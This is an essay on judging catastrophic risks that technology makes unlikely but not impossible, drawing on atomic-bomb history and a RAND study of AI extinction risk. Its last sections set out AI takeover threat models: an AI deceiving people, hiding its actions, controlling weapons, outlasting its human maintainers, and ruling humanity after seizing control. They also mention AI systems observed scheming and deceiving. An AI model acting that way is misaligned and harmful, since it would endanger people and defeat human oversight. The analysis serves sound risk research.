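# Deciding about catastrophes that new technology makes unlikely but not impossible

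## Unlikely, difficult and impossible

A catastrophic tail risk is a small chance of an extremely large loss, such as the death of a large share of humanity. The phrase comes from statistics, where the "tails" of a distribution are the thin ends that contain rare, extreme outcomes. New technologies have raised such risks several times since the 1940s. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb asked whether its explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Half a century later, other physicists faced a similar question about particle colliders, machines that smash atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Governments and companies now ask whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could help someone kill on a vast scale or escape human control.

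Experts who study whether a new technology could cause a catastrophe often conclude that the catastrophe would be very hard to bring about, but that they cannot rule it out. The right decision then depends a good deal on what they meant by "hard".

### Three claims behind "it can't happen"

A person who says "that can't happen" may mean that the laws of nature or logic rule out the outcome, whatever anyone tries. Only then is the outcome strictly impossible. The person may instead mean that the outcome is difficult, because nature allows it but the relevant people or machines can't currently do, afford or organise it. Or the person may mean only that nobody has yet described how it would happen.

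Suppose a parent of a three-year-old keeps tablets in a closed steel tin on a high kitchen shelf. The tablets cannot physically pass through the wall of the tin, and that will still be true in ten years. The child cannot reach the shelf today, but she will be able to when she grows, learns to push a chair across the floor, or finds an older cousin to help. The parent has also looked round the kitchen and found no way for her to climb up, but the reliability of that search depends on how long the parent looked and how well an adult can think like a three-year-old.

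Therefore, only claims about laws of nature warrant lasting confidence, and only as much as the physics behind them does. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a report calling a disaster impossible shows only that it is impossible if current beliefs are correct.

How difficult it is to cause a catastrophe changes over time. A feasibility barrier is anything that stands between a technology and the catastrophe, such as a physical limit, a scarce material, a missing skill, a cost, or the need for other people's help. Most of these barriers can fall. Before 1942, an atomic bomb was difficult in this sense because physics allowed it but nobody had the material. Skill barriers can fall faster. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming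 tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December, agents were often finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone who had based a safety case on what these systems could not do in February would have had to rewrite it.

"Nobody has described how" is the weakest of the three claims, but people easily mistake it for the strongest. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) observes that the disasters people have imagined for physics experiments mostly rest on hypothetical phenomena for which there is no evidence, but which do not at first sight contradict known laws. A lack of evidence for a phenomenon does not rule it out. Kent names two ways to do so. Closer analysis may show that the mechanism does contradict well-established principles, or that it would have left traces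 that somebody should almost certainly have seen by now. Until someone has shown one or the other, we can say only that no one knows of a way for the disaster to happen.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from AI, sorts possible disasters into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that have not occurred, and those that have occurred. When a team writes detailed scenarios, it moves events out of the unimagined group. This does not make the world more dangerous, because the team has either learned something about an existing danger or thought up a story that further work will show to be implausible.

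An outcome deserves serious attention when there is some reason to think that one course of action makes it more likely than another. Without that condition, all this might seem to justify worrying about everything, since hardly anything is strictly impossible. Ord and colleagues address this objection with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it will not destroy the world, but nobody has a plausible mechanism by which it would. Not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do the damage, so the two worries cancel.

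### Probability and expected loss

How difficult something is depends on what people can do, but how likely it is also depends on how many people try and for how long. If a single attempt at something has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, most people would call it difficult. But if a thousand people each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. Something easy can also be very unlikely to happen because nobody wants to do it.

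People naturally think of the probability of rolling a six as a frequency, because a six comes up about one time in six over many throws. A one-off catastrophe has no such series of throws. The laws of physics already determine whether a collider can destroy the Earth, just as a coin hidden under someone's hand has already landed heads or tails. In both cases, the probability measures how strongly a person should believe in the outcome given their evidence, so it can change with new evidence even though the facts stay the same.

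In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom argues that a fire in the atmosphere counted as a real risk at the time of the first atomic test, even though scientists now know it was physically impossible. The people who had to decide did not yet know this for certain and, like anyone else, could act only on their best current estimate.

A degree of belief has to obey the rules of probability and respond to evidence. Risk managers, however, often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, which are imprecise and which other experts dispute. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, recalls that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The essay argues that doing nothing while waiting for firmer estimates is also a choice, with its own risks.

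Once there is a probability, the simplest way to combine it with the size of the harm is to multiply. The expected loss of an outcome is its probability times the loss if it happens:

expected loss = *p* × *L*

The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone therefore means an expected loss of 0.000001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200 deaths. Almost certainly no one would die, and otherwise everyone would, but the expected loss lets us compare this risk with the risks of ordinary disasters.

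Not everybody agrees that a tiny probability should be multiplied by the number of lives at stake. Kent took a published figure of one in 50 million for the chance that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, would destroy the Earth, multiplied it by the six billion people then alive, and got an expected 120 deaths. This leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Kent doubted that any government would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, one of the physicists behind the one-in-50-million figure, thought it "absurd" to do the multiplication. Ord and colleagues side with Kent. They argue that the risk is *at least* as bad as its expected loss, whether decision-makers should simply minimise expected loss, as some theorists hold, or give very large losses extra weight, as others do. Decision theorists still disagree about whether tiny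 probabilities deserve their full weight in such calculations.

### An upper bound is not an estimate

Kent's figure of 120 deaths also needs qualifying, because the physicists had argued for one in 50 million as an upper limit on the chance of disaster, not as an estimate of it.

An upper bound on a probability is a figure that the probability has been shown not to exceed. In the same way, a suitcase that an airline has accepted under a 23-kilogram limit weighs at most 23 kilograms, and it may be empty. Kent stresses that the collider bounds came from *not* seeing something that people should have seen if the risk had been larger. That is consistent with any smaller risk, including zero, which is what current theory implies.

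A calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, makes it plain where a bound gets its value. They wanted to know how likely humanity is to die out from natural causes, such as asteroids or supervolcanoes, in any one year. Nobody can measure this directly, since *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct. But the species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is

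*P*(survive *t* years) = *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>

If the yearly risk of extinction were 0.000069, the chance of humans surviving for 200,000 years would be one in a million. Any higher rate would make their survival to today even less likely. The three researchers therefore rule such rates out and conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below about one in 14,000.

The same 200,000 years give a bound of one in 87,000 under a less strict standard, which rules out only rates that would have given humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long. Counting the two million years of the whole genus *Homo* lowers the bound to one in 870,000. The three calculations concern the same asteroids and differ only in the length of the record and the standard of proof. The true risk could be far below even the smallest figure.

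People who mistake a bound for an estimate may be alarmed by a number that reflects only thin evidence. Others may be reassured by a bound that looks small without asking what it is small compared with. For the second case, Kent proposes asking whether you would still go ahead if the true probability equalled the bound. If you would, the bound is reassurance enough; otherwise, the case for safety needs other support.

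### Technologies without a record

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their result is no reason to feel safe from dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear and biological warfare. Their formula shows why. If a technology has been in use for ten years without a catastrophe, the one-in-ten standard excludes only rates above about 0.23 a year. A rate of 0.23 means a roughly one in five chance of disaster every year. The formula also assumes that the danger stays constant, which is an odd assumption for a technology that keeps getting more powerful.

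Insurers and engineers normally work from much richer records. In the textbook insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues borrow, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event, so an insurer needs to know how often events occur and how much each one costs. Past claims supply both. Drug regulators are in a similar position. They may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it does to a patient. Medicine took more than a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count such harms.

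There is little historical data on the largest harms AI could cause. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists this lack of data among the main sources of uncertainty about AI risk. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the lawyer Alana McMullin says the insurance industry is "moving very quickly to limit this exposure" by excluding AI from liability policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to missing data on how often losses occur and how severe they are, which insurers need to set a price. Claims will eventually supply such data for the commercial harms that these policies mostly concern, but not for extinction.

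People learned to live with cars, chemical plants and epidemics partly by changing their habits after things went wrong. Bostrom argues that trial and error fails for a disaster that ends humanity or permanently cripples it, because there is no chance to try again. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that after an existential catastrophe caused by AI, nobody could add the safeguards that would have prevented it.

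Anyone who examines the record will always find that the final catastrophe has not happened yet, because otherwise nobody would be alive to examine it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked how far this survivorship bias could distort their figures. If the ability to do science could have arisen by chance at any point in human history, their strictest bound rises by a factor of about 1.2 at most. Survivors can learn nothing from the long record if that ability always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop, but the researchers consider such a rigid timetable implausible.

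Where records are missing, people tend to disagree about more than the numbers. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for climate economics and connects it with "Knightian" uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished known from unknown probabilities. AI fits the description well. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers dispute both the structure of the catastrophic scenarios and the values of their main parameters. Carpenter and colleagues think the situation is worse than the one Knight described, because he assumed that people could at least list the possible events.

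A person can still hold a degree of belief under deep uncertainty. But if a government's advisers put the same risk at one in ten and one in a million, it has no single figure to multiply by the population. Averaging the two would hide the advisers' disagreement, which is what the government most needs to know about. It may have to use decision rules that don't require agreed probabilities.

### The decision and its two errors

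Someone has to decide even when the evidence is inconclusive, and the options are usually to proceed, proceed with safeguards, wait for better evidence, or stop. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

Decision-makers can get any of these choices wrong, either by being overconfident and allowing a preventable catastrophe or by being too cautious and giving up benefits to avoid a danger that never existed. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the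 stakes of a proposed treaty to halt work towards superintelligent AI. Wrongly continuing the work could lead to human extinction, while a country that wrongly halted it would forgo economic, scientific and medical gains and might fall behind rivals that never signed.

Kent, who wanted much stricter limits on collider risks, grants that such limits could delay or prevent worthwhile experiments, and that basic research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives.

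The two errors need not be equally harmful. Rennels and colleagues compared climate policies across 100 combinations of economic and climate models, and measured regret, meaning how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much produced four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. Much of the imbalance came from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth, an effect that economists dispute. The imbalance therefore has to be estimated case by case, and too much caution could be the worse error for a technology with large, well-attested benefits and only a far-fetched route to disaster.

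The people responsible should first identify the barriers that prevent the technology from causing the catastrophe, and work out which are laws of nature and which are temporary shortages of skill or money. Then they should test the barriers by looking for ways around them and, where it is safe, by experiment. The results go into a safety argument, which is reasoning and evidence meant to show that the catastrophe will not happen or is very improbable. Because such arguments sometimes contain mistakes, the next step is to allow for error. After that, it makes sense to weigh the stakes and choose, and to set limits in advance on how much risk anyone may run and what would make them stop. Groups that start by weighing the stakes tend to quarrel over probabilities for which neither side has any grounds.

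## Identifying what stands in the way

Building an atomic bomb was difficult in 1933, 1939 and 1964, but for different reasons each time. Some of those reasons disappeared within weeks, while others still hold. So the first step in judging a difficulty is to list each feasibility barrier separately and ask what would remove it. Most barriers are one of five kinds.

| Kind of barrier | What would remove it | How people would notice |
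|---|---|---|
| Law of nature | Nothing, if the law really applies; but the person who cites it may be mistaken | An experiment gives a result that the argument forbids, or somebody finds a different mechanism |
| Material | A new source, better refining, or a substitute | Unusual orders, new mines, new plants |
| Knowledge and skill | A discovery, a publication, training, or a tool that does the skilled part | New results in journals, or beginners succeeding at what only experts could do |
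| Cost and organisation | A rich sponsor, cheaper equipment, or a government that takes charge | Budgets, recruitment, construction |
| Nobody wants the outcome | A war, a rivalry or a grievance | Threats, statements of intent, sudden secrecy about work that used to be open |

The atomic bomb is a good case to practise on because leading physicists left a record of what they thought stood in the way, and historians can check that record against what happened.

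### What Rutherford called moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that talk of atomic power was "moonshine". He was calling it difficult, not impossible. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission, his remark was about using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". People now tell it as the standard story of an expert who declared something impossible shortly before it happened.

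Reports of the speech soon dropped the qualifier. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's report of the meeting, shortened the warning to "the merest moonshine". In Rutherford's native New Zealand, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) reported two days after the speech that experiments had *proved* such hopes to be moonshine.

Rutherford had a specific barrier in mind. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, two physicists in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles), far more than the proton had carried. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the machine used nearly six million times as much energy as it released, so Rutherford was right about this method. Backreaction's *Advent calendar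 #23* (2011), a physicists' blog post, compares it to running an engine on antimatter made at the CERN particle laboratory.

The historian John Jenkin, whose paper Backreaction summarises, goes further and argues that Rutherford knew there might be other ways to release the energy, especially with neutrons. Neutrons have no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. Jenkin also suggests that Rutherford played down the prospect to delay a terrible new weapon for as long as possible.

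There is good evidence that Rutherford thought nuclear energy might one day be usable. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. The evidence that he deliberately concealed this view is thinner. Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether the remark to Hankey was a real intuition or idle chat, and Rutherford sounded just as dismissive in private as in public. He told his old friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, that he slept soundly, because if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet".

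That argument treats the Earth's history as a long experiment. It works for events that happen often in nature, but not for refined uranium stacked in blocks of very pure graphite, an arrangement that does not occur in nature and that engineers later built. Otto Frisch, one of the two physicists who first explained fission, made the same mistake in 1939 when he concluded from the existence of uranium deposits that a chain reaction could not get enough neutrons.

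The American physicist Robert Millikan argued instead that there was too little suitable material, because only the heavy, radioactive elements would release energy by breaking up, and these make up less than one per cent of all matter. Badash and colleagues reply that one per cent of the Earth's minable crust is still an enormous amount. Millikan had also overlooked fusion, in which light nuclei release energy by joining together.

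### The missing neutrons

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Berlin for London, read about Rutherford's speech in the newspaper and wanted to prove him wrong. Anderson, a physicist who later worked with both Fermi and Szilard, tells in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* how the answer came to Szilard as he crossed a London street. If one neutron could split a nucleus and the nucleus gave off two neutrons, those two could split two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After ten rounds there would be about a thousand neutrons, and after twenty about a million.

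A chain reaction of this kind gets round Rutherford's barrier because it supplies its own particles, so nobody has to keep using energy to fire them at the target. But it needs an element that can sustain it, and in 1933 nobody knew of one. Szilard wrongly guessed beryllium. He patented the general idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He later hoped indium would work, but it didn't, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

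That same week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms, so the uranium nuclei must have broken in two. Physicists soon called this fission. Szilard cabled London to ask the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

Some physicists had been better prepared for this than others. In 1934 someone asked the Soviet theorist Lev Landau whether nuclear energy was science fiction. Landau said that it looked that way with charged particles, but that if anyone found a reaction that neutrons could start and that released more neutrons, "one is all set". He had named both the barrier and the observation that would show it was gone. Two years later Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, said only that the goal seemed to get more remote as knowledge of nuclear reactions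 advanced, which gave nobody a way to decide what to watch for.

Even an apparent law of nature could be disproved within hours. When news of fission reached Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer "proved" from theory that it could not happen. A few hours later, he saw the electrical pulses from splitting uranium on a colleague's screen. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

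### "Ten per cent"

A chain reaction was possible only if uranium nuclei gave off enough neutrons as they split, which the discovery of fission had not settled. Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi discussed this question at Columbia University. Fermi had arrived from Italy a few weeks earlier, just after winning the Nobel Prize for his work with neutrons. Rabi was one of the physicists who had publicly agreed with Rutherford in 1933.

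The account comes from Szilard's *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), a typescript of his recollections that includes transcribed tapes. He places the conversation after a conference in Washington that opened on 26 January 1939, and before he wrote a letter dated 2 February. Fermi was answering a narrow question about a process that several laboratories had just observed. Some retellings skip from the London street in 1933 to this conversation, so he seems to be dismissing a bare idea.

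Szilard asked Rabi to tell Fermi that the work should stay secret because it might lead to bombs. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if a doctor gave him that chance of dying from pneumonia.

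Fermi's figure was reasonable. Anderson, then Fermi's assistant, writes that nothing known at the time guaranteed that neutrons would come out. Fermi also did not ignore the question. Anderson's notebook for 29 January lists the experiments that Fermi wanted to start at once.

In Szilard's account, nobody disputed the ten per cent estimate, but he and Fermi disagreed about what to do with it. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility that the chain reaction would work, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would and taking every precaution. Fermi's caution protects science from false claims and is right for deciding what to put in a textbook, while Szilard's protects people from harm. A committee that asks its experts for a "conservative" estimate should say which kind it wants, because the two can lead to opposite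 advice on the same evidence.

In this case, removing the uncertainty took little money or time. Szilard borrowed 2,000 dollars from an inventor friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and his colleague Walter Zinn found the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's group and a team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot found them at about the same time. Szilard tried to persuade everyone to keep the result secret, but Joliot published, and Columbia then released its own papers. By that spring, anyone who read the journals could know that a chain reaction might be possible.

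Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, retell the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that people can sometimes see that a drastic technology is possible before the rest of the world does, and that even a great expert's first intuitions about such changes are a poor guide. They ask what physical argument Fermi had for "Nuts!" and suspect that the idea just felt crazy to him.

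Yudkowsky and Soares reject the moral that we should worry about every remote possibility that could kill us. They say that ten per cent is not remote, and that a sufficiently remote possibility would not be worth thinking about. People often quote Rabi's reply to support worrying about one-in-a-million risks, but he was not discussing risks that small.

The criticism of Fermi is only partly fair. Without evidence either way, he was entitled to be unsure, though saying "Nuts!" was too dismissive. Finding the neutrons did not show that ten per cent was a bad estimate, since things with a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. His mistake, if he made one, was to treat ten per cent as a reason not to prepare.

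### Materials, money and a reason to build

Physicists were still far from being able to build a bomb. In February 1939 Bohr suggested that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. It is chemically almost identical to the rest, so it is very hard to separate. The physicist Edward Teller later recalled Bohr insisting that nobody could separate enough of it without turning the whole country into a factory.

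Bohr was roughly right about the size of the job. *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026) describes how the American project mobilised industry on an unprecedented scale, with uranium plants in Tennessee and reactors in Washington State. The size of the job stopped Britain, although it had much the same knowledge as the United States. Britain had started its own programme and shared its findings with the Americans, but it was short of money and under German bombing, so it could not build large separation plants at home and came to depend on American industry.

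Physicists had misjudged other parts of the problem. In 1939 they generally thought that a bomb would need several tonnes of uranium. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made with nearly pure uranium-235 would be small enough for an aircraft to carry, so the material barrier was much lower than physicists had thought. That same year Louis Turner of Princeton pointed out that a reactor running on ordinary uranium would produce a new element, now called plutonium, which might also undergo fission. Using plutonium could avoid the need to separate uranium, and Szilard admitted that neither he nor Fermi had thought of it.

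Some of the materials were scarce only because nobody had wanted them before. Uranium is more common in the Earth's crust than silver, but Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* notes that hardly anyone had tried to refine it on a large scale before 1939. One of the few suppliers of reasonably pure metal was Westinghouse's lamp division, which used sunlight to make small amounts on a factory roof in New Jersey. The best graphite on the market was not pure enough. By December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago had enough of both materials to run the first reactor. Shortages like these end when somebody places a large order, which outsiders can sometimes detect. Szilard understood this in July 1939, when his first concern was to warn the Belgian government not to let Germany have uranium from Belgium's colony in the Congo.

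For two years, the project mostly lacked a government that wanted a bomb. The US Navy declined to fund the research in March 1939, and the first federal grant was 6,000 dollars. By Szilard's account, no chain-reaction experiments were under way in the United States between June 1939 and April 1940. When scientists discussed spending half a million dollars, the chairman of the government's uranium committee worried that Congress would investigate if the chain reaction proved impossible. According to *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002), Fermi did not believe in a bomb until 1941. The government committed itself to exploring full-scale development that October, and approved construction soon after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Less than four years later, the United States had built and used two kinds of bomb.

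It is therefore risky to treat barriers as independent and multiply their probabilities of falling. Suppose an adviser in 1939 had thought that the shortages of material, money and organisation each had a one in ten chance of ending within six years. If the shortages were independent, the chance of all three ending would be one in a thousand. But if the same event would end all three, such as a war that made a government want the bomb, the chance would be close to one in ten. Anyone listing barriers should ask which of them a single change could remove.

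### Barriers that held

People retell the stories of Rutherford and Fermi because these experts called something infeasible and turned out to be wrong, so the stories are poor evidence of how reliable such judgments are. Suppose that experts say "that won't work" about 200 inventions and are right about 190 of them. A book of famous blunders will contain only the other ten, so someone who relied on it would think that experts are usually wrong when they call something infeasible.

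Many early doubts about atomic energy turned out to be justified. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light people's bicycles. A few years later newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. The chemist Frederick Soddy wrote in 1903 that the Earth might be a store of explosives waiting for a detonator, and physicists later asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The people who doubted these ideas were right, but they are rarely quoted. Szilard was wrong about beryllium and indium before he was right about uranium. To find out how often experts err, someone would have to collect their denials before anyone knew the outcomes, and count all of them.

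Forecasts of how nuclear weapons would spread turned out too pessimistic. US President Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than fifty years after 1975, there are nine. No terrorist group or other non-state organisation is known to have built a nuclear weapon.

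But Kennedy had added "unless we are successful". He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and a partial ban followed within months, then a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. Forecasts like his may have helped to prevent what they described, so the danger could have been real despite the low number. The low number also does not mean that bombs are too hard for most countries to build. Germany and Japan have had the industry and the scientists for decades and have chosen not to. The main barrier for countries like these is that their governments do not want a bomb, and that could change in much less time than it takes to build a reactor.

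One way to learn which barriers matter most is to remove one and see how much difficulty is left. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, did this in the 1960s. It wanted to know whether a country with limited resources could design a bomb without access to secrets, much as researchers now run trials to see how far AI helps people with dangerous tasks. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' term for any future nuclear power. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, has compiled what the government has released about it.

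The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use only unclassified sources, and they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give away an answer. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a complete design. Weapons experts at the laboratory judged that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

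Two or three clever people could do the design, but getting the material would have been far harder. According to a cost estimate in the project's report, producing the plutonium would be the main expense. The necessary plants would cost about 60 million dollars in the money of the time, plus about 10 million a year to run, and would need a staff of several hundred.

People sometimes overestimate what the experiment tested. The three men never built anything, and the cost estimate assumed that their imaginary country already had suitable workshops and explosives plants. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, thought that most technical people would find skill much harder to pass on than blueprints. He also doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs in their field. They also had an advantage over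 the wartime scientists that every later designer shares, because they already knew that a bomb could work.

Selden said decades later that a technically skilled terrorist group with a lot of resources could "certainly" manage it. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments can count this material, guard it and notice when some goes missing, but they can't control a published idea this way, as Szilard found in 1939.

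## Searching for a path to catastrophe

A list of barriers covers only the routes to catastrophe that somebody has thought of. To find out whether the barriers prevent catastrophe, someone has to look for a way past them. The physicists of the Nth Country Experiment did this for the design of a bomb. In May 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American research institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a broader search. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked whether an AI system could kill every human.

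### What the RAND team looked for

The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started out sceptical. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat (Vermeer, 2025, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Scientific American). They thought humans were too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out.

They then tried to prove their hypothesis wrong, and one good scenario would have been enough. But the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario that might well work doesn't refute it unless someone can show that it would work.

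The team asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They counted only complete extinction, so an event that killed more than eight billion people but left enough survivors to revive the species would not qualify. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

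The researchers examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. For nuclear war, they supposed that an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They concluded that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would be cataclysmic but would probably leave some survivors, and they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with these weapons. This finding depends on the size of today's arsenals. Their RAND colleague Edward Geist agrees in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* that existing weapons could probably not kill everyone, but adds that a country could build an arsenal that plausibly would "if it really wanted to".

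The researchers were less sure about disease. Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but in the report passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, and could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them after the people who run the power stations and data centres had died.

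Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

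The search was less reassuring than the article's subtitle, according to which "a little math" shows extinction "wouldn't be that easy". One of the three routes came close to refuting the hypothesis and another remained open. According to The Sociable, the researchers also accepted that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Judging each route separately can therefore make extinction look harder than it is.

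### Immensely challenging, but not excluded

The researchers identified four things that an AI would need to wipe out humanity. It would need the goal of causing extinction. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide its actions for long enough. Finally, it would have to keep working without human maintainers, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

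Vermeer says that an AI that didn't meet all four conditions would fail, so he calls the scenarios "immensely challenging" and says that none could happen by accident. But no law of nature prevents an AI from meeting all four. Vermeer thinks that someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps without intending to, since developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems that can scheme and deceive.

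He still rejects the precautionary argument for stopping AI development. He thinks stopping would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits, but they care a great deal. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. These measures would be useful even if AI never posed an extinction risk.

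The case for these measures is stronger than the case against stopping. A person can value AI's benefits highly and still want to stop if the chance of extinction is large enough. The team didn't estimate that chance and doubted that such estimates help policymakers. A temporary halt would also delay most of the benefits, not eliminate them, although people who died in the meantime would miss them. The search doesn't settle how to weigh these considerations.

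### Routes the team did not examine

The following month, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied that the RAND team had given no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. To show that it would do so, the team would have had to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves.

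This objection is stronger against some of RAND's findings than others. The world has about 12,000 warheads no matter who controls them, and intelligence alone doesn't add to their number. But persuading people, avoiding detection and inventing new methods all depend on skill, and a human team can report only that it did not find a way to do them.

RAND's defenders answer that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that anyone who believes in a fourth route should describe it. They have a point, because no evidence could count against the claim that a clever enough machine would "think of something". However, people can be right that a route exists and wrong about what it is. Szilard was right in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, but if someone had asked him to name the element, he would have said beryllium rather than uranium.

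The Observatory also argued that an AI could take control of humanity without killing most of it. Its example was the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after losing about 0.01 per cent of its population in the attack. The Observatory reasoned that once an AI was in charge, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

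The comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and could enforce orders after the surrender. The Dutch government continued the war from London, and the occupation ended after five years. An AI would need machines or willing people to enforce its rule, and would have to keep control indefinitely. But the Observatory is right that ruling people could be much easier than killing everyone at once. Two of RAND's four conditions would be easier to meet, because an AI that already ruled would have less need to hide and could keep people alive to maintain its data centres until it had robots to replace them.

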